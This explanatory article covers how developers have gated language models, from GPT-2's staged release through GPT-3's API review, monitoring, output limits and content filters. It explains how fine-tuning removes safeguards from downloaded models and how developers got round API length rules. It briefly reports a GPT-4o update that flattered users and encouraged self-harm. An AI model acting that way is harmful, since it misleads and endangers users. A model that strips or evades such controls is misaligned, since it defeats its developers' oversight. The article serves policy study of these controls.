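# Access controls on large language models from GPT-3 and Gopher onward: what API gating prevents and what it does not

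## What it means to control access to a language model, and the GPT-2 precedent

Access control for a large language model is the set of rules and technical checks a developer uses to decide who may use the model and for what. The model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders send it text over the internet and get text back. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, adopted this arrangement for GPT-3 in 2020, and it became the usual way to sell the strongest models. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, went further and kept its model Gopher inside the company. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited some of their models to customers they had vetted. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download. Since 2019, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-2, people have disagreed about whether gating improves safety or mainly protects a business.

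### Weights, APIs and the path of a request

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, describes training as a game of guess the missing word. The model receives text from the internet and predicts what comes next, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strength of its internal connections according to how good the prediction was. These strengths are called weights, or parameters, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

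Once training ends, a language model's weights are a file, which for GPT-2 is about six gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Producing the file takes a large dataset and a great deal of computing, but copying it takes minutes. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, for instance to teach it the vocabulary of tax law or to remove a safeguard.

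An application programming interface, or API, lets people use a model without having a copy of its file. Suppose a small firm is building a tool that drafts replies to customer complaints. When the firm opens an account, the model's developer can ask who it is and what it plans to build before issuing a key, a long password that the firm's software attaches to every request. When someone enters a complaint, the software sends it to the developer's server, which counts the request against the account's quota so that one customer cannot produce a million messages overnight. A content filter, a classifier that separates acceptable text from unacceptable, can then block the request before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the model writes a reply, which a filter can also check. The server logs the exchange, so staff can later search weeks of one account's traffic for patterns that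 no single message would reveal. Between requests, the developer can also replace the model with a retrained version or cancel the key.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviews most of these tools and warns that none is enough alone. Publishing the weights disables nearly all of them.

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once anyone can download the weights |
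|---|---|---|
| Admission | Developer checks identity and purpose | Gone; a licence can forbid some uses, but the developer cannot see breaches |
| Volume limits | Developer caps each account | Gone; the user's hardware sets the limit |
| Input filter | Stops a request before the model sees it | Developer can supply one, and the user can delete it |
| Output filter | Stops a reply before it leaves the server | Developer can supply one, and the user can delete it |
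| Logging | Shows what each account does | Gone |
| Changing the model | Reaches every customer at once | Developer can publish a new version, but old copies keep working |
| Cutting off access | Developer cancels the key | Impossible |

A downloaded model keeps whatever training put into its weights, including any tendency to refuse certain requests, but the downloader can fine-tune the refusals away. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make them harder to remove. They see more promise in leaving whole scientific fields out of the training data, because fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge the model never learned. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Filtering reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant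 to biological weapons, but one attempt on an OpenAI model did not work.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, sorts releases into six levels. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, and Gopher is one of her examples. In a gradual or staged release, the developer publishes in steps and watches for harm between them. A hosted model is used through a web page or chat window, an API lets outside software call the model, a downloadable model comes as a file of weights, and a fully open one also comes with its training data and code. Staged release is a timetable, while the other levels are kinds of access. At several levels, the developer can also limit who gets access. It can restrict downloads to approved researchers, for example, though Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers share files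 with one another. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

The most important step for safety is the one from API access to downloadable weights, where *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary. This is because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous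 version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

A published model file is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore separates release from access, and counts resources and ease of use as part of access. The largest models need hardware that few individuals own, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced groups, which are also the groups one would least want to have them.

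### The harms a gate might address

The simplest case is a customer who opens an account to do harm, such as writing phishing emails. Admission checks may turn that customer away, quotas limit the damage, and logs give staff a chance to notice the misuse. For example, OpenAI (2024) reported shutting out state-backed hackers, who could have continued unseen if they had run a model on their own machines.

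Controlling access is harder when an honest customer has dishonest users. The firm with the complaints tool may pass every check, and a stranger may then use the tool to draft threats. The developer sees the firm's API key on the request but may know nothing about the person typing. It can filter the text and require the firm to police its users, but it then depends on how well the firm does so.

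Vetting users does not prevent accidental harm, such as when a model gives a well-meaning person dangerous advice. Being able to change the model does help, as with GPT-4o. Accidental harm is a particular problem for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and that a repaired version helps only the downstream developers who choose to install it.

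Hosting a model keeps its weights away from customers unless someone steals them, but every reply carries some information about the model. A customer who collects enough replies can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Quotas and monitoring can slow distillation but cannot rule it out while the API still answers questions.

Controlling access to one model does not stop people from training a comparable model or downloading one from somebody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore describes an approach based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Much of the argument about GPT-2 was about marginal risk and how many months it would take to disappear.

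### GPT-2 and the fear of mass-produced disinformation

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a news story that included an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and about half the attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried OpenAI: misleading news, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, spam and phishing. The company released a small version with 117 million parameters but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work and hoped only to limit how many did so at first.

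Shevlane interviewed people at OpenAI about the decision and found that their motives were mixed. A senior member, whom the thesis calls Cameron, remembered colleagues describing the model as deep fakes for text and urging the company not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron also called the decision symbolic. The company wanted to change the field's publishing habits before the stakes became high. It also wanted to speak first, because Google researchers had just named the generation of long, realistic articles as an exciting application of their work.

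In May 2019 OpenAI called its plan staged release and published a version about three times as large as the first. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. In the meantime it shared the larger versions with a few outside research groups, under agreements that limited how the groups could use them.

### The dispute

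Many language researchers were annoyed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summed up, without endorsing, their complaint that the model was mostly a bigger version of one OpenAI had already published and that the secrecy served to generate headlines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that journalists had used the full model before independent researchers could, and that the public got a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a proper risk assessment. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described sudden, heavy coverage about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. Some of this criticism was unfair to OpenAI. As Shevlane observes, a laboratory cannot warn about a new capability without also claiming credit for it, and researchers paid more attention to the claim of credit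 than to the warning.

The complaint about research had more substance. Google had published the weights of its language model BERT only months earlier, and much further research had followed. EFF feared that other private laboratories would now feel free to withhold their results, and it asked OpenAI to give academics the full model. It also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it private until the vendor has fixed it. GPT-2 had no vendor, nobody was working on a fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

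Howard, who helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, argued that the hard part in technology is usually showing that something can be done, and OpenAI had just shown it. Others now needed only the money to repeat it. He estimated that the computing for one training run cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. That price would keep out students and small charities but would hardly deter a foreign government that wanted to swing an election, which he thought the most likely abuser. Withholding the model would also leave the targets of such a campaign with fewer tools for detecting machine-written text. He did think that withholding it would provide at least a couple of months of extra time, which he considered valuable. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

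Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the company in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was fake grassroots support. Somebody had flooded an American regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, which were detected because they were nearly identical. A model like GPT-2 could word each one differently at almost no cost. Zelikman expected a copy to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, but he still thought the delay worthwhile because it gave lawmakers a chance to respond and the field a fairly harmless case to practise on.

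The defence rested on the fact that nobody can take back a release. A doctoral student at Berkeley favoured open publication because it lets the whole field probe a model, but told Shevlane that by the time open testing shows that people can misuse a model, "it's too late". Staged release is meant to get round this problem by making each irreversible step small. However, a small model may not reveal what a large one can do, and the argument for waiting is much weaker if somebody else publishes in the meantime.

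### The replications

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The most awkward case was Grover, which came in late May from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Grover specialised in fake news articles, and the team also used it to build detectors. They did not post the largest version online at first, but when researchers emailed the lead author, Rowan Zellers, he looked up their names on Google and then sent it to them. His group had asked to study GPT-2, and OpenAI had offered only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version.

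In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him for free. OpenAI's secrecy about the model was part of what attracted him to the project. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, talked to him about Russian disinformation but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of far more powerful systems, then persuaded him by arguing that GPT-2 would do little damage, but that it would be a pity to punish the first laboratory that tried to take its time. Leahy kept his model private. It also turned out to be weaker than he had first believed, though he maintained in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that this did not affect his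 reasons for withholding it.

In August, however, two graduate students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, worked with colleagues to publish a model of GPT-2's full size. In *OpenGPT-2*, they remarked that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult. They had used $500,000 of free computing from Google, though by their own account they wasted most of it, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. They too had first wanted to study GPT-2 but had not got access. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model.

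Google gave computing away partly for commercial reasons. It was competing with the chipmaker Nvidia, and large models trained on Google's processors were good advertising. This free computing worked against a policy that relied on the cost of computing.

Other groups did hold back: Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's timetable, and Nvidia published the code but not the weights of a model five times the size of GPT-2. Shevlane calls the episode a partial success and estimates that it delayed public access to a comparable model by four to seven months, which is longer than Howard's minimum and about what Zelikman expected. Firms with internal reviews and a public image to protect were easier to persuade to hold back than students and university departments.

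### What OpenAI concluded

By November, the partner studies had given OpenAI some evidence. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August and 6.07 for the one published in May. OpenAI took the small difference between the full model and the August version as a reason to publish the full model. The score had risen more between the May and August versions. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had selected some of GPT-2's samples, as a propagandist would.

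A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and the model produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. For example, if the detector also misclassified 5% of human writing, then in a set of 10,000 posts with 100 written by a machine, it would catch 95 of the machine's posts but wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. In August the company had said that a working detection system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

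OpenAI still published the full model, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That statement deserves some caution because people were running GPT-2 on their own machines, so the company had no logs to consult, though it could follow public discussion and ask experts what they inferred. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined actors could build such models without its help. Larger models had come out since August, and OpenAI said it was completing the sequence of releases partly to give others a full test case. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

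Companies kept withholding language models after the original reason for doing so no longer applied. Over the following months, Google and Microsoft announced large language models and quietly kept the weights, and Solaiman's survey finds that closed and restricted releases became more common from GPT-2 onward. Clark, by then at Anthropic, later had second thoughts about the original decision. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark compared it to a trader who may be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20. GPT-3 was far more expensive to reproduce, and OpenAI abandoned staged release for that model and sold access through an API.

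## GPT-3: admission, review and monitoring of API customers

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 with models from the GPT-3 family, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Users could set the model a task by putting a few examples at the top of a request. The firm with the complaints tool, for instance, could paste in three old complaints with a good reply under each, add a new complaint, and get a reply in the same style. GPT-2 would usually have needed fine-tuning for that. People could now direct a language model without knowing anything about machine learning. Until late 2022, OpenAI tried to check customers or their applications before the applications reached the public.

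### Three reasons for an API

When OpenAI (2020) announced the API, it gave three main reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations except big companies could run such large and expensive models themselves, and OpenAI hoped the API would make the models available to smaller organisations. Finally, an API made it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could widen access gradually and withdraw it from anyone who did harm.

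Only the point about misuse concerns safety. Revenue is a business reason, even if some of the money pays for safety research. The model was also expensive to run. At four bytes per weight, GPT-3 would fill about 700 gigabytes, compared with six for GPT-2. No single graphics processor could hold it in 2021, as Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reported from a talk by Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. That expense is a reason to offer a hosted version, but OpenAI could have done so and published the weights as well. Cheap hosting even increases the risk of misuse, since spammers who could never have run the model themselves can use it unless someone keeps them out.

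OpenAI's plans for controlling access to the API changed quickly. In July 2020 it said that it would end access for harmful uses and that it had individually vetted everyone in the private beta. By 18 September, it had added a compulsory review of each application before launch. It could also now cut off customers whose applications had too few guardrails against misuse by users, even if the customers themselves meant no harm.

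### From the waitlist to a live application

Developers had to request access to the GPT-3 API and join a waitlist. The private beta was to be free and last two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists Reddit, the legal research company Casetext and the companion chatbot Replika among the organisations that had tried the API before launch. Until November 2021, developers had to wait for OpenAI to review them before they could experiment with the API, as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) recounts. Academics applied through a separate programme, which gave priority to research on fairness and representation. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI was admitting very few of them.

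Once admitted, a developer could build a prototype but had to follow OpenAI's use-case guidelines to launch it. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) advised reading the guidelines before investing much time, because OpenAI decided case by case and approval was not guaranteed. OpenAI defined safety broadly, as freedom from conditions that can cause physical, psychological or social harm, and counted distress and misinformation among the harms. Tingiris's sample application could answer questions only from a file of answers the developer had supplied, a type of use OpenAI almost always approved. OpenAI made clear in February 2021 that it did not allow generators of tweets and Instagram posts. It also prohibited applications that led people to think a human was replying. This rule came up when a developer called Harish asked on the company's forum, in *Is mention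 of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app*, whether an app had to name the model.

Then came production review, which OpenAI later renamed app review. Its staff asked five questions about each application:

- Is this a use that OpenAI currently supports?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who will use it?

Applicants filled in a web form from OpenAI. They gave a LinkedIn profile and a website, described their use of GPT-3 in no more than five lines, stated how much text a user could enter and receive, and explained their safeguards, such as filtering or human checking. They also sent a video of up to two minutes for each feature, which had to show how the application handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or further questions.

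The form gave reviewers little to go on besides the developer's own account. A dishonest applicant could describe a harmless product and film it behaving well. The review was better suited to careless developers, who might never have considered what an abusive user would type until they had to film it. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, a user named jkane asked what counted most, and an OpenAI employee confirmed that the main purpose was to ensure that products were safe. The employee added that the company tried to give rejected applicants feedback so they could amend their product. Several developers wanted examples of successful requests because they could not tell how OpenAI treated borderline cases.

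Developers had to submit an application for review once it served the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues and beta testers. The rule came up on the forum when a developer with the username Cents asked about a document-formatting tool. Another developer in the thread wanted to use GPT-3 only to spot musicians' names in public comments. The software would look up the names in a database and then discard the model's output. An OpenAI employee recommended a review even for that, because a live product would still use the output. According to Packt's developer guide *Going live*, a developer who skipped the review could lose the API key immediately and without warning, and perhaps the account permanently.

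Approved customers received a token quota. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI charged roughly $60 per million tokens for davinci, its most capable GPT-3 model, counting both the text sent and the text returned. If a propagandist sent 150 tokens of examples with each request and got back a 30-token post, $100 would pay for more than 9,000 posts, at about a cent each. Price alone would not have stopped much abuse, so a cap on volume mattered.

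OpenAI also limited how much an application could write at a time. Developers noted in *Content Completer requirements library*, another forum discussion, that tools that wrote about a topic of the user's choice could return no more than 30 tokens, or about two sentences. The company had studied earlier influence operations in which people wrote long misleading articles by hand, and it expected customers to automate that work. The limit makes articles tedious to produce, but two sentences are enough for a tweet.

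Once an application launched, OpenAI relied on monitoring. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and the API was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading all of it would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI instead watched for signs of misuse, attacked some applications to find weaknesses, and had a filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. It also required developers to add safeguards before launch, such as rate limits, user verification or human review of the output.

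As a last resort, OpenAI could terminate a customer's access for harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam, astroturfing (faking grassroots support) or the missing guardrails already mentioned. It could also demand changes from an approved customer first, as it did with the text game AI Dungeon.

### Why open-ended applications worried OpenAI

The question about open-endedness shaped what customers could build more than the other four review questions did. OpenAI considered an application especially prone to misuse if it allowed "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts". The clearest example is a website with an empty text box that returns whatever the model writes. Approving such a site lets thousands of strangers do almost everything an API customer can.

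The complaints tool is much harder to abuse. It wraps each complaint in fixed instructions and returns a short reply to an employee, who decides whether to send it. A spammer would have to disguise every request as a complaint and get an employee to approve the result. OpenAI's suggested constraints work similarly. Limits on length and on who may log in reduce how much text an abuser can get, topic limits restrict what the text can be about, and a human in the loop slows the process. These constraints also make the product less useful, because a novelist who wants help with a chapter needs an open-ended tool as much as a propagandist does.

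Some rules were easy to get round. OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers that accepted at most 150 tokens and ran its content filter. In the forum discussion *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the limit applied to the user's whole text or to each request, and concluded that splitting a 600-token text into four requests might be acceptable. In another discussion, a developer wondered whether one could avoid the summariser rule by uploading a text as a reference document and having the question-answering service summarise it. Both developers seem to have been trying in good faith to understand the rules, but a determined abuser could have asked the same questions.

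OpenAI did not apply its limits equally. Developers who had to stay within 30 tokens saw older products return whole paragraphs. One got 147 tokens out of a writing tool called ShortlyAI and considered it practically a copy of the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying the model. Another asked whether the company was helping to create monopolies for those who came first. OpenAI replied that some products had older approvals, that it worked with selected partners to develop its guidelines, and that some products ran partly on other companies' models. The exceptions are understandable, since withdrawing an approval can ruin a small company, but they were hard to justify on safety grounds because an old product with a text box is as easy to abuse as a new one.

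Chatbots caused more disagreement. OpenAI wanted them to have a clear business purpose or value to the user, and one reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quoted its reasons from the documentation. A chatbot might give someone with a medical emergency the wrong advice, encourage self-harm or gambling, or persuade people to think badly of a group. The developer who had started the discussion said that the rules had changed halfway through development and that the product was no longer allowed. A developer also objected to the ban on romantic and sexual replies, and thought that OpenAI was protecting its reputation. It probably was, at least in part, but it may also have had users in mind. One participant had built a general chatbot without the content filter and asked it whether certain racist words were racist. It repeatedly answered no, which is bad for both users and OpenAI's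 reputation.

### What outsiders found with early access

OpenAI gave a few outside groups access so they could study misuse. One was the centre at the Middlebury Institute that had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist material. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, collected extremist writing in several forms, including forum threads and manifestos, and gave GPT-3 short extracts to continue. To avoid picking only the best results, they published samples from the first or second attempt.

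The main change since GPT-2 was that the researchers had less work to do. They had trained GPT-2 for 10 to 12 hours on a large set of manifestos, after which everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed no such training. It gave mostly neutral and accurate answers to neutral questions about a conspiracy theory, but when the researchers put three slanted questions and answers in front of the same questions, its answers consistently followed the theory. It could also imitate a discussion among several forum members and write understandable Russian from English descriptions, though with more grammatical mistakes.

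McGuffie and Newhouse assessed the text against four features of online radicalisation drawn from earlier research, such as whether it strengthens a group's identity or makes a movement look large. They did not show it to readers or count how often the model succeeded, and they recommended a survey as a next step. Their study therefore establishes that GPT-3 could produce fluent extremist text with little effort, but not whether the text would radicalise anyone.

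"The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models" called OpenAI's preventive measures strong and expressed more concern about copies of GPT-3 without safeguards. Its experiment provides little support for the first judgement, because OpenAI had admitted the researchers through its academic programme to study how extremists might misuse the model. To test the controls, someone would have had to open an ordinary account, behave like an extremist and see how long the account lasted.

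CSET also had free access from OpenAI. Its *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change, and needed little human help. It was good at expanding a headline into a story, though fine-tuning made the results more consistent. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the test used only five Associated Press articles from 2020, and the rewritten versions scored lower for authenticity than real ones. GPT-3 easily copied the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, though the researchers could not tell how potential followers would react. With a person helping, it took minutes to produce messages aimed at particular religious or racial groups.

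The sixth task was persuasion. About 1,700 people took a survey about withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. After reading five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, twice as many respondents opposed the sanctions, though this could reflect little change in overall opinion if few people had opposed them before. The Next Web (2021) criticised the coverage of the study and argued that GPT-3 could not dupe people on its own. That is a fair point, since people had picked the messages, but picking five good messages from a batch is quick and a propagandist would do it too.

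Later research supports CSET on the main point. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a US survey experiment in which GPT-3 wrote articles on the same topics as six articles from real covert propaganda campaigns. People who read GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuaded as those who read the originals from Iran or Russia (summarised in Stanford HAI, 2024). The experiment used the davinci model, so this ability was already available through OpenAI's API while the company was deciding whom to admit.

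CSET thought that China and Russia could build a system like GPT-3 themselves and could almost certainly obtain the computing power, though that would be harder. Lohn said that large campaigns with GPT-3 were too expensive for individual hackers but affordable for powerful states. Controls on the API thus had the most effect on people between these extremes, who had a little money, no ability to train a model, and something to sell or promote. CSET also considered it hopeless to detect machine-written messages from the text and advised going after the fake accounts that spread them. Unlike a social network, OpenAI knew which customer had requested a given text, provided the text came from its own model.

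### What OpenAI found among its customers

OpenAI's fullest account of actual misuse is *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022). The company reported that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than the influence operations it had mainly planned for. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated such uses or not expected them to be so common. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy covering it.

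OpenAI had aimed its first rules at disinformation, but most of the misuse it caught was of other kinds. This does not prove that the fear of disinformation was exaggerated. Propagandists may have stayed away because they expected OpenAI to watch them, or may have used the API unnoticed, since a false political message is harder to recognise than an advertisement for a miracle cure. They may also have found human writers good enough. OpenAI continued to work on the problem, and its staff helped write *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023).

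OpenAI tested its limits on output length in a pilot study that let some customers generate long texts, and concluded that the limits had little effect on how often people violated its policies. It came to think that short posts that spread or amplify misleading content could be the greater danger. CSET had found ten months earlier that GPT-3 was at its best with short messages. OpenAI had not overlooked short text completely, since it already refused tweet generators. But for perhaps two years, the 30-token rule and others like it had inconvenienced novelists and copywriters for little benefit. OpenAI could not have run the pilot or relaxed the rule afterwards without an API.

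"Hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret. OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers at the time. If it stopped 200 to 900 actors among 20,000 to 90,000 developers, it caught between 0.2% and 4.5% of them, a range too wide to be of much use. This calculation also assumes that the actors were developers, but many may have been users of somebody else's application. The figure also excludes anyone OpenAI failed to catch. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, had told Axios in November 2021 that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low", but he gave no number.

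OpenAI never published an incident rate for this period. It did not disclose how many applications it reviewed and refused, how many approved ones later broke the rules, or how long misuse usually lasted before someone noticed. It also did not publish how often its reviewers and monitoring wrongly cut off customers or missed violations. Only OpenAI could have produced these figures, which would have been the best evidence of whether its controls worked. In March 2022 it said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

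Three months later, on 2 June, OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended in *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) that providers disclose what they learn about safety and misuse. They also recommended that providers publish usage rules prohibiting spam, fraud and astroturfing, and enforce them with methods such as rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. They advised providers to reduce accidental harm, for example by documenting a model's known weaknesses, and to ensure decent working conditions for the people who review its output.

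Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the recommendations. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford centre for research on such models, praised them as a first step but wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help write the norms. The recommendations set no thresholds and had no means of enforcement. A common standard could have eased each company's fear of losing customers to a laxer competitor, but only if all of them had to follow it. OpenAI stopped requiring advance approval of applications less than five months after recommending approval, among other methods.

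### The end of advance review

OpenAI loosened its controls in steps. It announced the end of the waitlist on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), and the changelog in its *Usage policies* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the dates of the later changes.

| Date | What changed for developers |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | Anyone in a supported country can sign up and experiment at once; applications still need approval before launch |
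| 19 January 2022 | OpenAI simplifies its guidelines for copywriting and article-writing tools |
| 9 March 2022 | OpenAI reorganises its guidelines as "App Review" |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers submit an application but no longer wait for approval, provided they follow the policies |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer register applications; OpenAI looks for violations with automated and manual monitoring |

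Before November 2021, OpenAI checked both the developer and the application. For the following year it checked only the application, and from November 2022 an ordinary customer could launch a product without anyone at OpenAI reviewing either. OpenAI kept its filters, usage limits and monitoring, and could still cancel a customer's API key.

OpenAI said that progress with safeguards had made it possible to remove the waitlist, and later that it had grown more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Some evidence supports this. By late 2021 it offered developers a free content filter and had models that followed instructions better than the original GPT-3. When it ended the waitlist, it also became more specific about prohibited content, publishing a list of categories that included political campaigning, malware and adult material. It banned adult material because its system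 could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. That ban turned away potential customers, which suggests that growth was not OpenAI's only aim.

OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. In August 2021 AI21 Labs opened a model with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, to any developer who signed up. The headline of VentureBeat's *Stuck in GPT-3's waitlist* (2021) practically advertised the model to OpenAI's frustrated applicants, and OpenAI removed the waitlist two months after the article appeared. Axios noted that the change should help OpenAI's business grow. In the forum discussion *Length of outputs*, one developer pointed out that some providers were less restrictive, and another thought this explained how Copy.ai could offer an Instagram caption generator that OpenAI's rules prohibited. But AI21 also required approval before a customer could deploy a commercial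 product, so competition from AI21 may explain why OpenAI ended its waitlist better than it explains why OpenAI ended review.

The two motives are hardest to separate in the case of copywriting. Welinder said that customers did a lot of it, and OpenAI simplified its rules for it in January 2022. Six weeks later, the company used fully automated copywriting as its example of something that can benefit content producers but harm the information ecosystem as a whole.

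Review may also have caught too little to be worth keeping, however good or bad OpenAI's monitoring was. It depended on what developers said they would do, and someone selling fake medicine would be unlikely to say so. Monitoring looks at what people do, but it works only after the model has written something harmful. It also cannot make a careless developer think about abuse before launch, which was probably the form's most useful effect. Dropping review made sense on safety grounds, and saved money, if reviewers were approving nearly everything, but it removed a real safeguard if they were regularly turning away dangerous products.

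Refusal rates, and violation rates before and after each change, could have settled the question. Without them, the most plausible explanation is that monitoring had improved enough for OpenAI to feel comfortable and that the business gave it a reason not to wait for more proof. OpenAI had also changed its mind about open-ended products. Its guidelines had once barred customers from offering more than two sentences of text on topics of the user's choice, but on 30 November 2022, three weeks after it stopped registering applications, it released ChatGPT, a general chatbot that would write at length on almost any topic.

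OpenAI still requires advance approval in some cases. It sets an approved monthly usage limit for each organisation, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. Since 20 November 2026, companies have needed its review and approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, but not if they only build the models into a product. OpenAI's reviewers drew a similar distinction in 2020 between an empty text box and a tool with a narrow purpose.

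## OpenAI's content filter and Moderation endpoint

As OpenAI checked applications less before launch, it relied more on software that checks the text itself. Its staff could not read the billions of words that passed through the API each day, so they needed a classifier to pick out the small part worth a person's attention. Customers also needed one to keep their products from sending people abusive text. OpenAI first gave them the content filter, which they were using by April 2021 and which put each text into one of three classes. In August 2022, OpenAI introduced the Moderation endpoint to replace it, which gives each text a score for each of several kinds of harm. (An endpoint is a server address that handles one kind of request.) Neither tool blocked anything by itself; the customer's software had to send the text for checking and then act on the result.

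### How the first filter chose a label

The content filter was a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to produce a label. A bilingual copy of OpenAI's documentation, *OpenAI API ドキュメント 日本語訳|#2 GET STARTED 後編*, preserves the instructions. The customer's software put the text after an opening marker, added a line with the word "Label:", and asked the model for exactly one token. With the randomness turned down to zero, the model returned the token with the highest probability:

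- 0 meant that the text was safe.
- 1 meant that it was sensitive, for example because it dealt with politics, religion, race or nationality.
- 2 meant that it was unsafe, for example because it was profane, hateful or sexual.

The content filter could label harmless text 1. In an April 2021 test in the forum tutorial *Getting Started with the OpenAI API and Node.js/JavaScript*, it gave that label to the question "What religion are you?" OpenAI recommended that customers withhold only texts labelled 2. They could then ask GPT-3 for another answer, which might be better, or ask the user to try a different request.

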